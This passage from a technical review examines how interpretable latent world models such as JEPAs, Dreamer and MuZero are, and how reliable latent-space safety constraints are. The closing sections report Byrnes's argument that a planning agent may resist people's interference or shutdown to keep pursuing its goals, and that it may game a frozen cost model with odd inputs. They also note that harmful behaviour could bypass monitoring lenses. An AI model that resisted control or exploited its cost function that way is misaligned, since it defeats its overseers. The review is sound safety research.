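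A sparse autoencoder trained on such states would appear to work, but its features would be arbitrary. With 192 Gaussian coordinates, the number in LeWorldModel, one can choose any set of perpendicular axes and build a dictionary from both directions of each axis. If limited to 64 active features, this dictionary keeps each state's 64 largest coordinates along those axes, by absolute value. These contain about 82 per cent of the variance, whichever axes one chose. A trained dictionary might score higher, but every rotated copy of it would score equally well, and the random starting weights would determine which copy training found. A codebook would likewise divide a round cloud of states into arbitrary regions.

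The argument applies only to methods that use only the distribution of the latent states. It doesn't apply to DSReg, which also uses the observations, and differences in how fast the variables change can also reveal the axes. The argument is also limited to the output that SIGReg constrains. Activations inside the encoder can have any distribution, so a sparse autoencoder might find meaningful features there. V-JEPA 2 has no Gaussian constraint, so the argument can't explain the weak results of Liu's codebook.

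Real latent states are also only roughly Gaussian, and SIGReg may miss the deviations that a dictionary method needs. It tests random directions, and in a large latent space each of these mixes many variables, which makes the result close to Gaussian. Suppose there are 192 independent variables, each with a Laplace distribution. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is 3. Along a random direction, excess kurtosis averages only about 0.05. SIGReg would therefore hardly penalise an encoder that stored these variables on separate axes, and a dictionary method could still find them.

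A developer can also train a model to favour some axes over others. *SparseJEPA* (2025) does this by adding a sparsity penalty to the latent states, with the aim of grouping related information. The penalty would work against SIGReg if a model used both, because SIGReg pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian, which favours no axis.

To test whether a sparse autoencoder has found real features in an existing LeJEPA or LeWorldModel, a researcher could train one on the model's latent states and, as a control, another on Gaussian noise with the same covariance. If both reconstruct their data equally well, the directions in the first autoencoder's dictionary are probably arbitrary.

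## Dreamer and MuZero, where reconstruction or reward shapes the latent space

A JEPA's loss involves neither pixels nor rewards, so nothing outside the model fixes the meaning of its latent axes. Dreamer and MuZero tie the latent state to something observable, because Dreamer learns to reconstruct the camera image from it and MuZero learns to predict rewards and good moves. If the training target determines how readable a latent space is, probes should find different things in each.

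### Dreamer's state and its decoder

Dreamer is a series of reinforcement-learning agents that practise in futures predicted by a world model. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dreamer's third version trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a common notation for world models to describe the two parts of Dreamer's latent state. A recurrent part carries memory from step to step. A sampled part adds information from the current frame, as continuous numbers in the first version and as a set of categories from the second version on. At each step, the model updates the memory using the previous state and the action. One network then predicts a distribution for the sampled part from the memory alone, and another computes one from the memory and the new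 frame. Training penalises the difference between these two distributions, along with errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward. To simulate a future, the model uses the first network, which doesn't need a frame.

The decoder guards against collapse but does not fix the coordinates, because its first layers can undo any invertible map applied to the state.

Categorical latents cannot be rotated, but they can still mix variables. Suppose a cup and a knife can each be on the left or the right. One code stores the side of each object. Another stores the cup's side and whether the two objects are on the same side. A decoder can draw all four scenes from either code. But if the scenes are equally common, a linear probe on the second code explains none of the variance in the knife's side, while a nonlinear probe recovers it perfectly.

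Dreamer's prediction penalty somewhat favors the separate code, which records each object's side in its own category. If each object independently switches sides with probability 0.1 per step, the penalty for this code is 0.94 bits per step. It rises to 1.15 bits for a code that records the cup's side and whether the two objects are on the same side, because Dreamer predicts each category separately. But the recurrent part of Dreamer's state is an ordinary vector, which can mix the two objects freely.

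### What a decoded image shows

A decoder lets a person see what an edit to the latent state changes. In the earlier model, the first axis, u, mixes the positions of the cup and the knife. Raising u and decoding the result would show both objects moving, so a person could see without labels that u does not track the cup alone. A decoder also makes predicted futures visible. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), which applies a latent world model to exploration by automated vehicles, lists failure analysis and human oversight among the benefits of this.

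Someone still has to find an object, such as a cup, in a reconstructed image before measuring anything about it. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting world models offered a way to query the states of objects or physical parameters while the model runs.

A decoded frame can also leave out information in the state. Two states that differ only in whether a ball is moving left or right may decode to the same picture. The difference appears once the model predicts a few more frames.

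Small objects are at risk for another reason. The ball in the Atari game Breakout covers only a pixel or two of a 64×64 frame, so a model can lose it at almost no cost in average pixel error. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* provides some relevant evidence from IRIS, which compresses frames into tokens and predicts the next ones, and DIAMOND, which generates frames by diffusion. Neither is a Dreamer model, but both learn to produce images. The table gives R² for the best layer in Breakout:

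| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the game score from raw pixels, so they are not very informative. The ball is a better test, and both models make it much easier to read than raw pixels do, though still not fully readable. In Pong, which has a simpler scene, the best linear probe scores for the ball were 0.97 and 0.98.

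Training on pixels does not guarantee a linear code either. In Breakout, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 on one of DIAMOND's later layers, while a small neural network scored 0.91.

The study's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that IRIS uses these variables. Shifting a middle layer's activations along a probe's weights changed the predicted tokens, and larger shifts changed them more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But larger shifts in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved.

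A decoder can also invent detail. If a state records that a cup is present but not its colour, the decoder has to fill in a colour, probably one that was common in training. Comparing the decoded image with the camera image exposes the mistake, but an imagined future has no camera image. Wang and colleagues list objects that appear or vanish without cause among the usual faults of generative world models. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) traces such faults to gaps in the training data. According to Hansen and Wang, in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, the models behind that finding follow the design of Dreamer 4 and were trained on 427 hours of video covering 210 tasks.

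Researchers can also train a decoder for a JEPA that has already been trained. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for V-JEPA 2 and several other encoders, after fine-tuning them on robot data. Picture quality did not reliably indicate what else a probe could read. Five of the models were within 0.7 decibels of each other in picture quality, but the R² of a probe for the robot's action ranged from 0.16 to 0.84. A decoder added afterwards also calls for more caution than Dreamer's, because training never required the latent state to contain what the decoder draws.

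### States that MuZero can merge

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no decoder. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. The first encodes past observations as a latent state. The second takes a state and an action and computes the next state and the immediate reward. The third computes a policy (how promising each move is) and a value (the expected future reward). A tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

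During training, the model runs K steps ahead along moves from a recorded game. The loss is

Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error], for k = 0 to K

plus a penalty on large weights. The targets for the policy and the value come from the search and the observed rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

Such a state can leave out anything that doesn't affect reward. Suppose a robot earns one point for moving a cup along a rail to a target, one step per move. The reward loses 10 per cent of its value for each move of delay. A knife also lies on the rail but never gets in the way.

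| Cup | Knife | Value | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps left of target | At the left end | 0.9 | Right |
| Two steps left of target | At the right end | 0.9 | Right |
| Two steps right of target | At the left end | 0.9 | Left |

A person would notice that the knife has moved between the two scenes with the cup on the left. But every sequence of moves earns the same reward in both, so MuZero can give them the same latent state. No probe could then recover the knife's position from that state, even a more flexible one trained on more labels. The scene with the cup on the right has the same value but a different best move, so MuZero has to represent it separately. If the available moves were "towards the target" and "away from it", the latent state could also omit which side the cup is on.

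*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) places models on a spectrum from faithful reconstruction to value-only compression, with JEPAs in between. Training encourages a JEPA to encode an object, such as a knife in a robot's view, if doing so helps predict the next latent state, whether or not the robot's reward depends on that object.

MuZero's loss allows the network to merge states but does not require it, so the network may keep the knife's position because nothing removes it. The task also affects how much can be merged. In Go, almost any stone can affect who wins, so a state that predicts value well probably has to keep most of the board. A model also has less freedom if it must give correct values for more policies and value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, in the limit, only the true dynamics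 satisfy this requirement. Even then, the three networks could compensate for an invertible change of coordinates, so the axes would still be arbitrary.

### How far MuZero's predictions can be trusted

MuZero has three readouts that need no labels: reward, value and policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurate the model's value predictions are. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For each agent, they compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave.

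Predictions a step or two ahead were almost exact, but the error grew with each step, up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The error was also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the learned policy in the search with one that treats all moves as equally promising. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search worked with the real game rules but failed completely with the learned model.

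The study did not probe the latent states, so it doesn't show whether MuZero merges scenes in practice. But its findings do limit what an interpreter can do with the built-in readouts. If someone edits a state and reads off the predicted value, the edited state may represent a situation the agent has never met, where these predictions are least reliable.

The results are more favourable in Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's search matched a search with perfect rules even at 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. The two results are compatible because MuZero's search still used the learned policy, which steers it towards familiar moves.

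### Whether prediction beats reconstruction

The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a probing study as evidence that prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes video latents relevant to action. The description fits the work of Yeom and colleagues, whose own claim is more cautious. They trained a small neural network to infer a robot arm's action from the features of its camera images, then tested it on tasks that the encoders had not seen. They also fine-tuned each encoder to predict actions and repeated the test. The scores are R² on four held-out tasks:

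| Model | Pretraining data | Pretraining target | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | Latent states | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Video | Pixels | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Images | Latent features | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos-1 tokenizer | Images | Pixels | −0.36 | −0.29 |

The largest gap is between models trained on video and models trained on still images. Before fine-tuning, VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, scored slightly higher than V-JEPA 2. In a more closely matched comparison after fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 led by only 0.863 to 0.829. This agrees with the physics probes, where a large pixel-trained model showed much the same transition as V-JEPA 2. Yeom and colleagues state that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differ in data and architecture.

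The scores before fine-tuning depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Over all 26 held-out tasks, V-JEPA 2's score fell to about zero and VideoMAE's to −0.19. In the matched comparison on the four tasks, fine-tuning on actions shuffled within each task lowered V-JEPA 2's score from 0.455 to 0.184. The improvement from fine-tuning on unshuffled actions therefore came from the link between movement and action, not from extra training alone.

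An unofficial reproduction of Dreamer 4 scored −0.04 with or without an added action loss, a result Yeom and colleagues call exploratory. Action probes may also be a poor test of models that receive the action as an input. When Yeom and colleagues gave a pixel-diffusion model the action during training, its score fell from 0.26 to −0.32, possibly because the visual features no longer needed to encode the action.

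### WorldModelLens

A fair comparison between model families would apply the same tests to each, but researchers usually rewrite their probing code for every model. WorldModelLens, an open-source library by Challagundla and colleagues, provides a common interface. Each model must have functions to encode an observation, advance the state, supply a starting state and sample a latent. A decoder, a reward predictor and other outputs are optional. The library has adapters for the three Dreamer versions, IRIS, I-JEPA and several other models, but none for MuZero.

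Its most useful function for this question replays a recorded sequence, overwrites a chosen activation and measures how the model's predicted future changes. Most of the editing experiments on JEPAs did not include this test. With Dreamer, a researcher could also decode the altered prediction and look at it.

Challagundla and colleagues have so far demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA. They ranked image patches by how much the predictor attended to them and by how much they affected its output, and the two rankings agreed weakly or not at all in all four layers. They describe the library as alpha software. Some adapters rebuild a model's architecture without loading the published weights, so their results would not describe the released model.

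### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Dreamer and MuZero offer little evidence about latent directions that track something people have never named, which is the hardest sense of "private". The closest evidence comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero is given the rules instead of learning a world model, but its network, like MuZero's, learns to predict good moves and the game's outcome.

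In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They trained linear probes on its layers at many points during training, using labels such as material balance and king safety computed by a conventional chess engine. Many of these concepts became linearly decodable as training went on, even though AlphaZero had learned only by playing against itself.

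Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They looked for directions in its latent space that separate positions along its preferred lines of play from those along worse ones. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that human games represented less well than AlphaZero's own games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles built around these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on a new set of puzzles.

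With four players, it is hard to separate learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles. The grandmasters also learned from examples, so a better score does not show that they could put the concept into words. Such a study is easier in chess than it would be for V-JEPA 2, because a strong engine can check whether a player found the right move. For an unnamed direction in a video model, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

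## Matching latent spaces to human words and judgments

Grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts from examples. The opposite problem is whether a video model represents the concepts that people already use. Many of these are not variables that generated the video. For example, a simulator stores a cup's position but has no variable for "in danger", which depends on the position, what lies below the cup and whether anyone minds if it breaks.

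Suppose a table runs from −2 to 2, the cup's position c follows a standard bell curve, and the cup is in danger near either edge. Under the LeJEPA theorem, the best latent state is a linear function of c and the other world variables, so a linear probe can recover the cup's position. But a linear probe for danger explains none of the variance in danger, because danger is equally common on the left and on the right.

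A nonlinear probe could still compute danger from c, and the encoder's earlier layers might represent it directly. Training a MuZero-style model with a penalty for broken cups would favor encoding danger more than training a JEPA does, because danger would predict the reward.

### Odd ones out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the largest collection of such choices, THINGS, with 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people on 1,854 pictures of objects. To get a model's choice, researchers compare its latent states for the three pictures, find the two that are most alike, and take the third picture as the odd one out. Random choices would agree with people a third of the time.

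Representational similarity analysis uses all the pairs at once. Researchers score how similar people find each pair of items and how similar the model's latent states are for the same pair, then correlate the two sets of scores.

Neither test needs labels for the axes, and rotating the latent space doesn't change either result. But both tests depend on how much each variable contributes to the distances. For example, if the cup is at 1.9, 1.0 and −1.9 in three scenes, someone thinking about danger would pick the second as the odd one out, since the cup is about to fall in the other two. If the latent state stores only c, the first two scenes are closest together, so the third is the odd one out. A model can therefore recover the world perfectly and still fail to match human judgments.

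*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that the large version of DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, agreed with people on only 41 per cent of THINGS triplets. Giving each coordinate its own weight raised agreement to 53 per cent, and a fitted linear map to 30 dimensions raised it to 57 per cent. The encoder therefore already represented much of what people rely on, but gave it the wrong weight. The fitted scores are less useful for judging whether a model is organised like human judgment, because the study found that very different models predicted people's choices about equally well.

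*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) used the same pictures for a harder task, matching a model's similarity structure to the human one without knowing which item was which. Self-supervised models performed near chance, while models trained with category labels or captions did better. The study's explanation is that the odd-one-out task encourages people to think about what objects are rather than how they look.

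### Judgments of social videos

In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tested V-JEPA 2 on judgments further from physics. They collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices from 245 people, who compared three-second clips of two people interacting. The scores below are squared rank correlations between human and model similarities on 50 videos held out of training. Because the human judgments are noisy, the highest score one could expect is 0.213, estimated by comparing two halves of the human data.

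| Source of the similarities | Score |
|---|---|
| One-sentence captions, encoded by a text model | 0.134 |
| X3D-M, the best video model without fine-tuning | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2 Large | 0.086 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 Base | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2 Large, fine-tuned on human choices | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 Base, fine-tuned on human choices | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 Base, fine-tuned on caption similarities | 0.123 |

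Before fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 reached about 40 per cent of the possible score. The captions did better, even though the participants never saw them. On the 368 test triplets, the captions matched people's judgments 70.4 per cent of the time and X3D-M matched them 68.5 per cent of the time. That difference is well within sampling error, so it is too small to show that vision models in general lack what language provides.

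The fine-tuning changed fewer than 2 per cent of the parameters and used only 200 videos, yet the improvement carried over to new videos. The same model improved less from imitating the captions, so people were using information that one-sentence captions leave out. Because fine-tuning altered the encoder, we cannot tell from this result whether the original V-JEPA 2 already represented that information. Fitting a linear map to the frozen latent states, as in the DINOv2 study, would be a better test.

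*Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (2026) compared distances between V-JEPA 2.1's representations of videos with human ratings of how similar the videos were in their main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. Masking out many of the model's coordinates improved the match on all five. The method learned the mask from the uncertainty of text-to-video generators. Since a mask keeps or drops whole coordinates, the improvement hints that V-JEPA 2.1's axes are not completely arbitrary. Repeating the test on randomly rotated axes would show whether the choice of axes matters.

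### A language model as translator

Another way to look for human concepts is to attach a language model to the encoder and ask the language model questions. V-JEPA 2's developers did this with a projector, a small network that turns the encoder's output vectors into the kind of vectors a language model receives for words. They trained the projector on image captions, then trained the projector and the whole language model together on questions about images, and finally on captions and questions about videos.

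V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained without text, but it can support answers in words when connected to a language model. In a controlled comparison with frozen encoders and 18 million training examples, V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 on seven video question-answering benchmarks. The best of three image encoders, one that had learned from captions, averaged 49.1. With 88.5 million examples and an 8-billion-parameter language model, the V-JEPA 2 system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, which covers memory, physics and semantics, and 76.9 on TempCompass, which tests understanding of time. It scored only 44.5 on MVP, which uses pairs of nearly identical videos.

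The answers do not show that the encoder represents the concepts in the questions. If the latent state contains the cup's position, the language model can learn from captions that cups near an edge tend to fall, and infer from the position that the cup may fall.

*V-JEPA-LM* shows how much depends on this training. Its researchers used 540 test items about whether one copy of a clip plays faster than, slower than or at the same speed as another. They fitted linear probes at several stages and compared them with the language model's answers. Some of the models had also trained on edited videos, for which the edit itself determines the right answer, such as clips played backwards or at a different speed. The table gives percentages correct, where guessing would score 33:

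| Encoder | Edited videos in training | Probe on encoder | Probe after projector | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | No | 86.7 | 83.5 | 33.7 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Yes | 86.8 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| SigLIP | Yes | 36.3 | at most 40 | 34.8 |

In the first row, the language model received the information about speed but did not use it, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the encoder lacks a concept. Comparing the last two rows provides a useful control, because the training examples were the same and only V-JEPA's features led to correct answers.

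Even so, some of the system's ability to judge speed came from the translator. Training on edited videos made speed easier to read after the projector than in the encoder. With longer training, the SigLIP system reached 55.7 per cent, although the probe on SigLIP's own features had been close to chance. Unless that probe missed something, the language model had learned to work out speed by comparing frames.

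### Predicting the meaning of the answer

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor et al., 2025) extended the JEPA design to language. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder turns the video into latent states, and a text encoder turns the correct answer into a vector. A predictor learns to predict that vector from the latent states and the question. The loss pulls each prediction towards the correct answer's vector and pushes it away from those of the other answers in the batch, which prevents collapse. To answer a multiple-choice question, the system picks the option whose vector is closest to the prediction. A separate decoder can turn the predicted vector into a sentence.

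Two correct answers in different words, such as "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark", can have nearly the same vector, so VL-JEPA isn't penalised for producing one instead of the other. It scored 61.5 per cent on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, and 69.9 per cent on TallyQA, which tests counting. These scores are similar to those of several older and larger vision–language models.

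VL-JEPA translates the output of a visual encoder, V-JEPA 2 Large, using a predictor that is larger than the encoder itself. The predictor has 490 million trainable parameters, and the encoder has about 300 million. On Something-Something v2, a benchmark of hand movements, VL-JEPA identified 19.3 per cent of actions after training on captions and 73.2 per cent after further training that included data similar to the benchmark's. The visual encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the whole improvement came from the predictor.

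In smaller experiments, Chen and colleagues varied only the text encoder, and average classification accuracy ranged from 19.5 to 33.9 per cent. When they started the predictor with random weights instead of weights from the language model Llama 3, accuracy on questions fell only from 42.5 to 40.6 per cent, and classification improved slightly. The predictor therefore did not depend much on knowledge from Llama, but it could still have learned to compute new concepts during its own training.

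### Controls for the translator

Several controls would help to separate what the encoder represents from what the translator computes:

- Train the same translator on an untrained encoder, and on the questions without any video. Success there would come from the translator or from guessable questions.
- Restrict the translator to a linear map, which cannot turn the cup's position into its distance from the nearest edge.
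- Leave every mention of danger out of the translator's training data, and then test whether it places endangered cups near the word "danger".
- Edit the encoder's latent state along the proposed direction, and check that both the answer and the video model's own prediction change as expected.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) come closest to the linear control. They connected frozen image encoders from the DINO family to a language model that they had fine-tuned only on text. They used image–caption pairs only to fit a linear map with orthonormal rows, which rotates the encoder's space and reduces its dimensions. The system scored 0.838 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match those written by people. The map cannot compute a nonlinear concept, so much of what the captions express must already have a roughly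 linear counterpart in the image encoder. The language model could still have added plausible details, such as the sea around a surfer.

The paper also has a theorem giving conditions under which such a map exists. Suppose one JEPA trains on pairs of images and another on pairs of texts, and the two items in each pair describe related scenes. If both sets of pairs link the same underlying scenes and the best solution is unique up to rotation, the two latent spaces differ only by a rotation. Finding that rotation generally takes only as many matched image-text examples as the latent space has dimensions. This extends the earlier question of agreement between separately trained vision models to agreement between vision and text models.

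The theorem assumes that each observation fully determines the scene, which a caption rarely does, and it does not cover world models with a learned predictor. The paper also shows that every direction one encoder uses to represent something absent from the other medium reduces the agreement between the two encoders. Balestriero and LeCun give the camera's viewpoint as an example. A robot has to track it, but no caption determines it, so no rotation can match it to text. Some directions that are important for control may therefore be the hardest to find with captions.

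### Why a vocabulary helps

Language models seem easier to interpret because their internal states eventually produce words. The last step multiplies the final state h by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The product gives each entry a score.

A language model's unembedding matrix, W_U, has a row for each word in the vocabulary, so it records which directions in the latent space favour which words. This does not make the individual axes meaningful, because the word scores can stay the same if someone rotates the internal states and all the weights that read or write them. W_U rotates too, but each row still corresponds to the same word. A JEPA compares its output only with another latent state and has no matrix that links directions to words.

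Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use this list to read earlier layers. They measure how a small change to the state at one layer would change the final state at the same position and later ones, and average the result over positions and a thousand texts. The resulting matrix J converts a state at that layer into its average effect on the final state. The word scores are then

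W_U norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. It requires no labelled examples.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, these swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

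This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the edit changes the model's final answer in a predictable way. But the answer might have changed only because the "ant" direction already contained some of the "6" direction, so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computed the answer from the concept.

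### Reading tools for latent models, and what words miss

A JEPA may be readable even though it has no built-in vocabulary. The Jacobian lens needs only some output with a known meaning, and a linear map such as the one in Balestriero and LeCun's captioner could provide it. If a matrix M converts an image's latent state into the space of text vectors, and t is the text vector for "cup", then Mᵀt is a direction for "cup" in the image model. A researcher could swap it with the direction for "knife" and see what the video model predicts next. Without such a test, the direction would show only how to describe the latent state in words, because V-JEPA 2's training never required it to produce words.

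The Jacobian lens also misses much of what happens in a language model. The part of a state that a few word directions can describe never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, though it has a large effect on some tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues represented intermediate concepts without using the lens, swapping the part that word directions describe changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder.

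Other tasks hardly depend on the word directions. In one test on a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, but when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width even though no number for the width appeared in the lens. Researchers would need probes, edits and dictionary methods to study processes like these, much as they would with a JEPA.

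The lens also works poorly for concepts that lack a single vocabulary entry. "Prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions to a model through its input, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The readout does not show how concepts relate, so "cup", "knife" and "left" would not show which object is on the left. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model's behaviour. They warn that training could make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it bypasses the word directions, as the choice of where to break a line does.

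## Safety constraints written over latent states

A word attached to a latent direction helps people describe what a model represents. A safety constraint on that direction has to be more reliable, because a robot will act on it. In the design that LeCun (2022) presented in a position paper and in lecture slides, a planner tries out action sequences in the world model and picks the one whose predicted latent states have the lowest total cost. If s_t is the latent state, a_t the action and C the cost, the planner minimises

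C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t)

The cost has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers things like damage to the robot and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The critic is a network trained to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. One kind of guardrail is a fixed term that assigns a high cost to unsafe states, such as being within half a metre of a person.

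LeCun argues that such a system is controllable because engineers design the intrinsic cost, the planner only minimises cost, and training changes the world model and the critic but not the intrinsic cost. His 2022 paper says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Steven Byrnes quotes this passage in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023).

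### Objections to the proposal

Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a very capable agent controllable or kind, and that the paper offers only a few vague suggestions. Some of these could make control harder. For example, an agent whose intrinsic cost rises when its battery is low has a reason to resist people who keep it from the charger. Removing the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity would not be enough, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and in control of its situation.

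An agent can resist interference as a means to some other goal, so LeCun's argument that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate doesn't answer Byrnes's objection. The objection applies only to an agent that can make plans involving people and their likely reactions. A planner that works a few arm movements ahead can't do this, so the objection applies more to the agent LeCun hopes to build than to current robots.

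Byrnes's other objection applies even to simple robots. The 2022 paper suggests that an agent could find human pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines engineers building this by having people rate video frames for whether someone is in pain, training a network to predict the ratings, and freezing it inside the intrinsic cost. The network must then correctly score situations unlike the rated frames, and the critic must do the same for unfamiliar plans. Planning makes errors more likely to matter, because a search for low cost also finds states whose cost is low only by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people until some odd texture produces an abnormally good score.

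An encoder that discards texture would prevent this particular error, because LeCun's cost module takes the estimated state of the world as input, not video frames. But the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. After retraining, an axis that used to encode the cup's position might encode a mixture of the cup and the knife, and a fixed limit on that axis would no longer apply to the cup's position alone. Engineers could freeze the encoder, or carry the limit over to the new latent space with a fitted matrix, as in *Social-JEPA*. The matrix is learned, however, so part of the guardrail would no longer be fixed.

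Byrnes argues that how to keep a powerful agent under human control is too important to treat as a detail that a position paper can leave for later.

### What current planners minimise

LeWorldModel's planner has no safety constraint and minimises only the distance to an encoded goal image. Two newer models, both called LeWAM and released in October 2026, add a policy that proposes actions. The first, from *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), has about 17 million parameters. Its policy suggests several action sequences, the world model predicts where each one leads, and gradient descent adjusts the actions to end closer to the goal. A small penalty discourages large departures from the policy's suggestions. Over ten simulated tasks, it succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel. Its objective contains only the goal distance and this penalty,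 neither of which concerns safety, and Fu and colleagues state that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms. Their tests on physical robots used the policy without the planner.

The other LeWAM comes from NVIDIA. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, added moving distractors to six simulated tasks. In five of them these were grey boxes, larger than the task objects, that never affected the task. The researchers then fitted linear probes for the task state and for the distractors' positions:

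| Model | Task state (R²) | Distractors (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWAM (NVIDIA) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Similar model that reconstructs images | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Hegde and colleagues count the zeros as a success, because the latent state leaves out irrelevant detail. But the zeros are a concern for a guardrail, because the encoder might also leave out a person who often walks past a robot without touching anything. That person has the same role in the training data as one of the grey boxes. A linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly, but a decoder trained on the frozen latent states also lost the distractors or drew them in the wrong place.

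### A limit of half a metre

Even when the latent state represents a person, the planner needs a readout of that person's position. The planning theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* doesn't remove this need, because it covers only costs that stay the same under every rotation of the state, and a limit on one variable is not such a cost. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes this rotation invariance as a strong assumption.

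Labelled data can solve this problem in the ideal case, where the latent state is a rotation of the true variables. A linear probe trained on the labels can then recover the person's position exactly, so a limit on the probe's output rules out the same plans as a limit on the position itself.

If a person is at position p and a robot at position r on the same line, the distance between them is |p − r|. This is a nonlinear function of the two positions, so a linear probe can miss it entirely. An engineer should therefore decode both positions and calculate the distance from them. Contact force is also nonlinear, since it is zero until two objects touch.

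Real readouts are also imperfect. On the simulated Reacher arm, the R² for the joint angles was about 0.95 with random exploration. With goal-directed data it averaged about 0.79 at the best frame separation. Suppose a readout of the distance to a person had these scores, and that the true distance has a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. The typical error is √(1 − R²) metres. If the true distance follows a bell curve around each reading, the effect on a 0.5 m limit is:

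| | R² = 0.95 | R² = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.22 m | 0.46 m |
| Chance that the person is within 0.5 m when the reading is 1 m | 1.3% | 14% |
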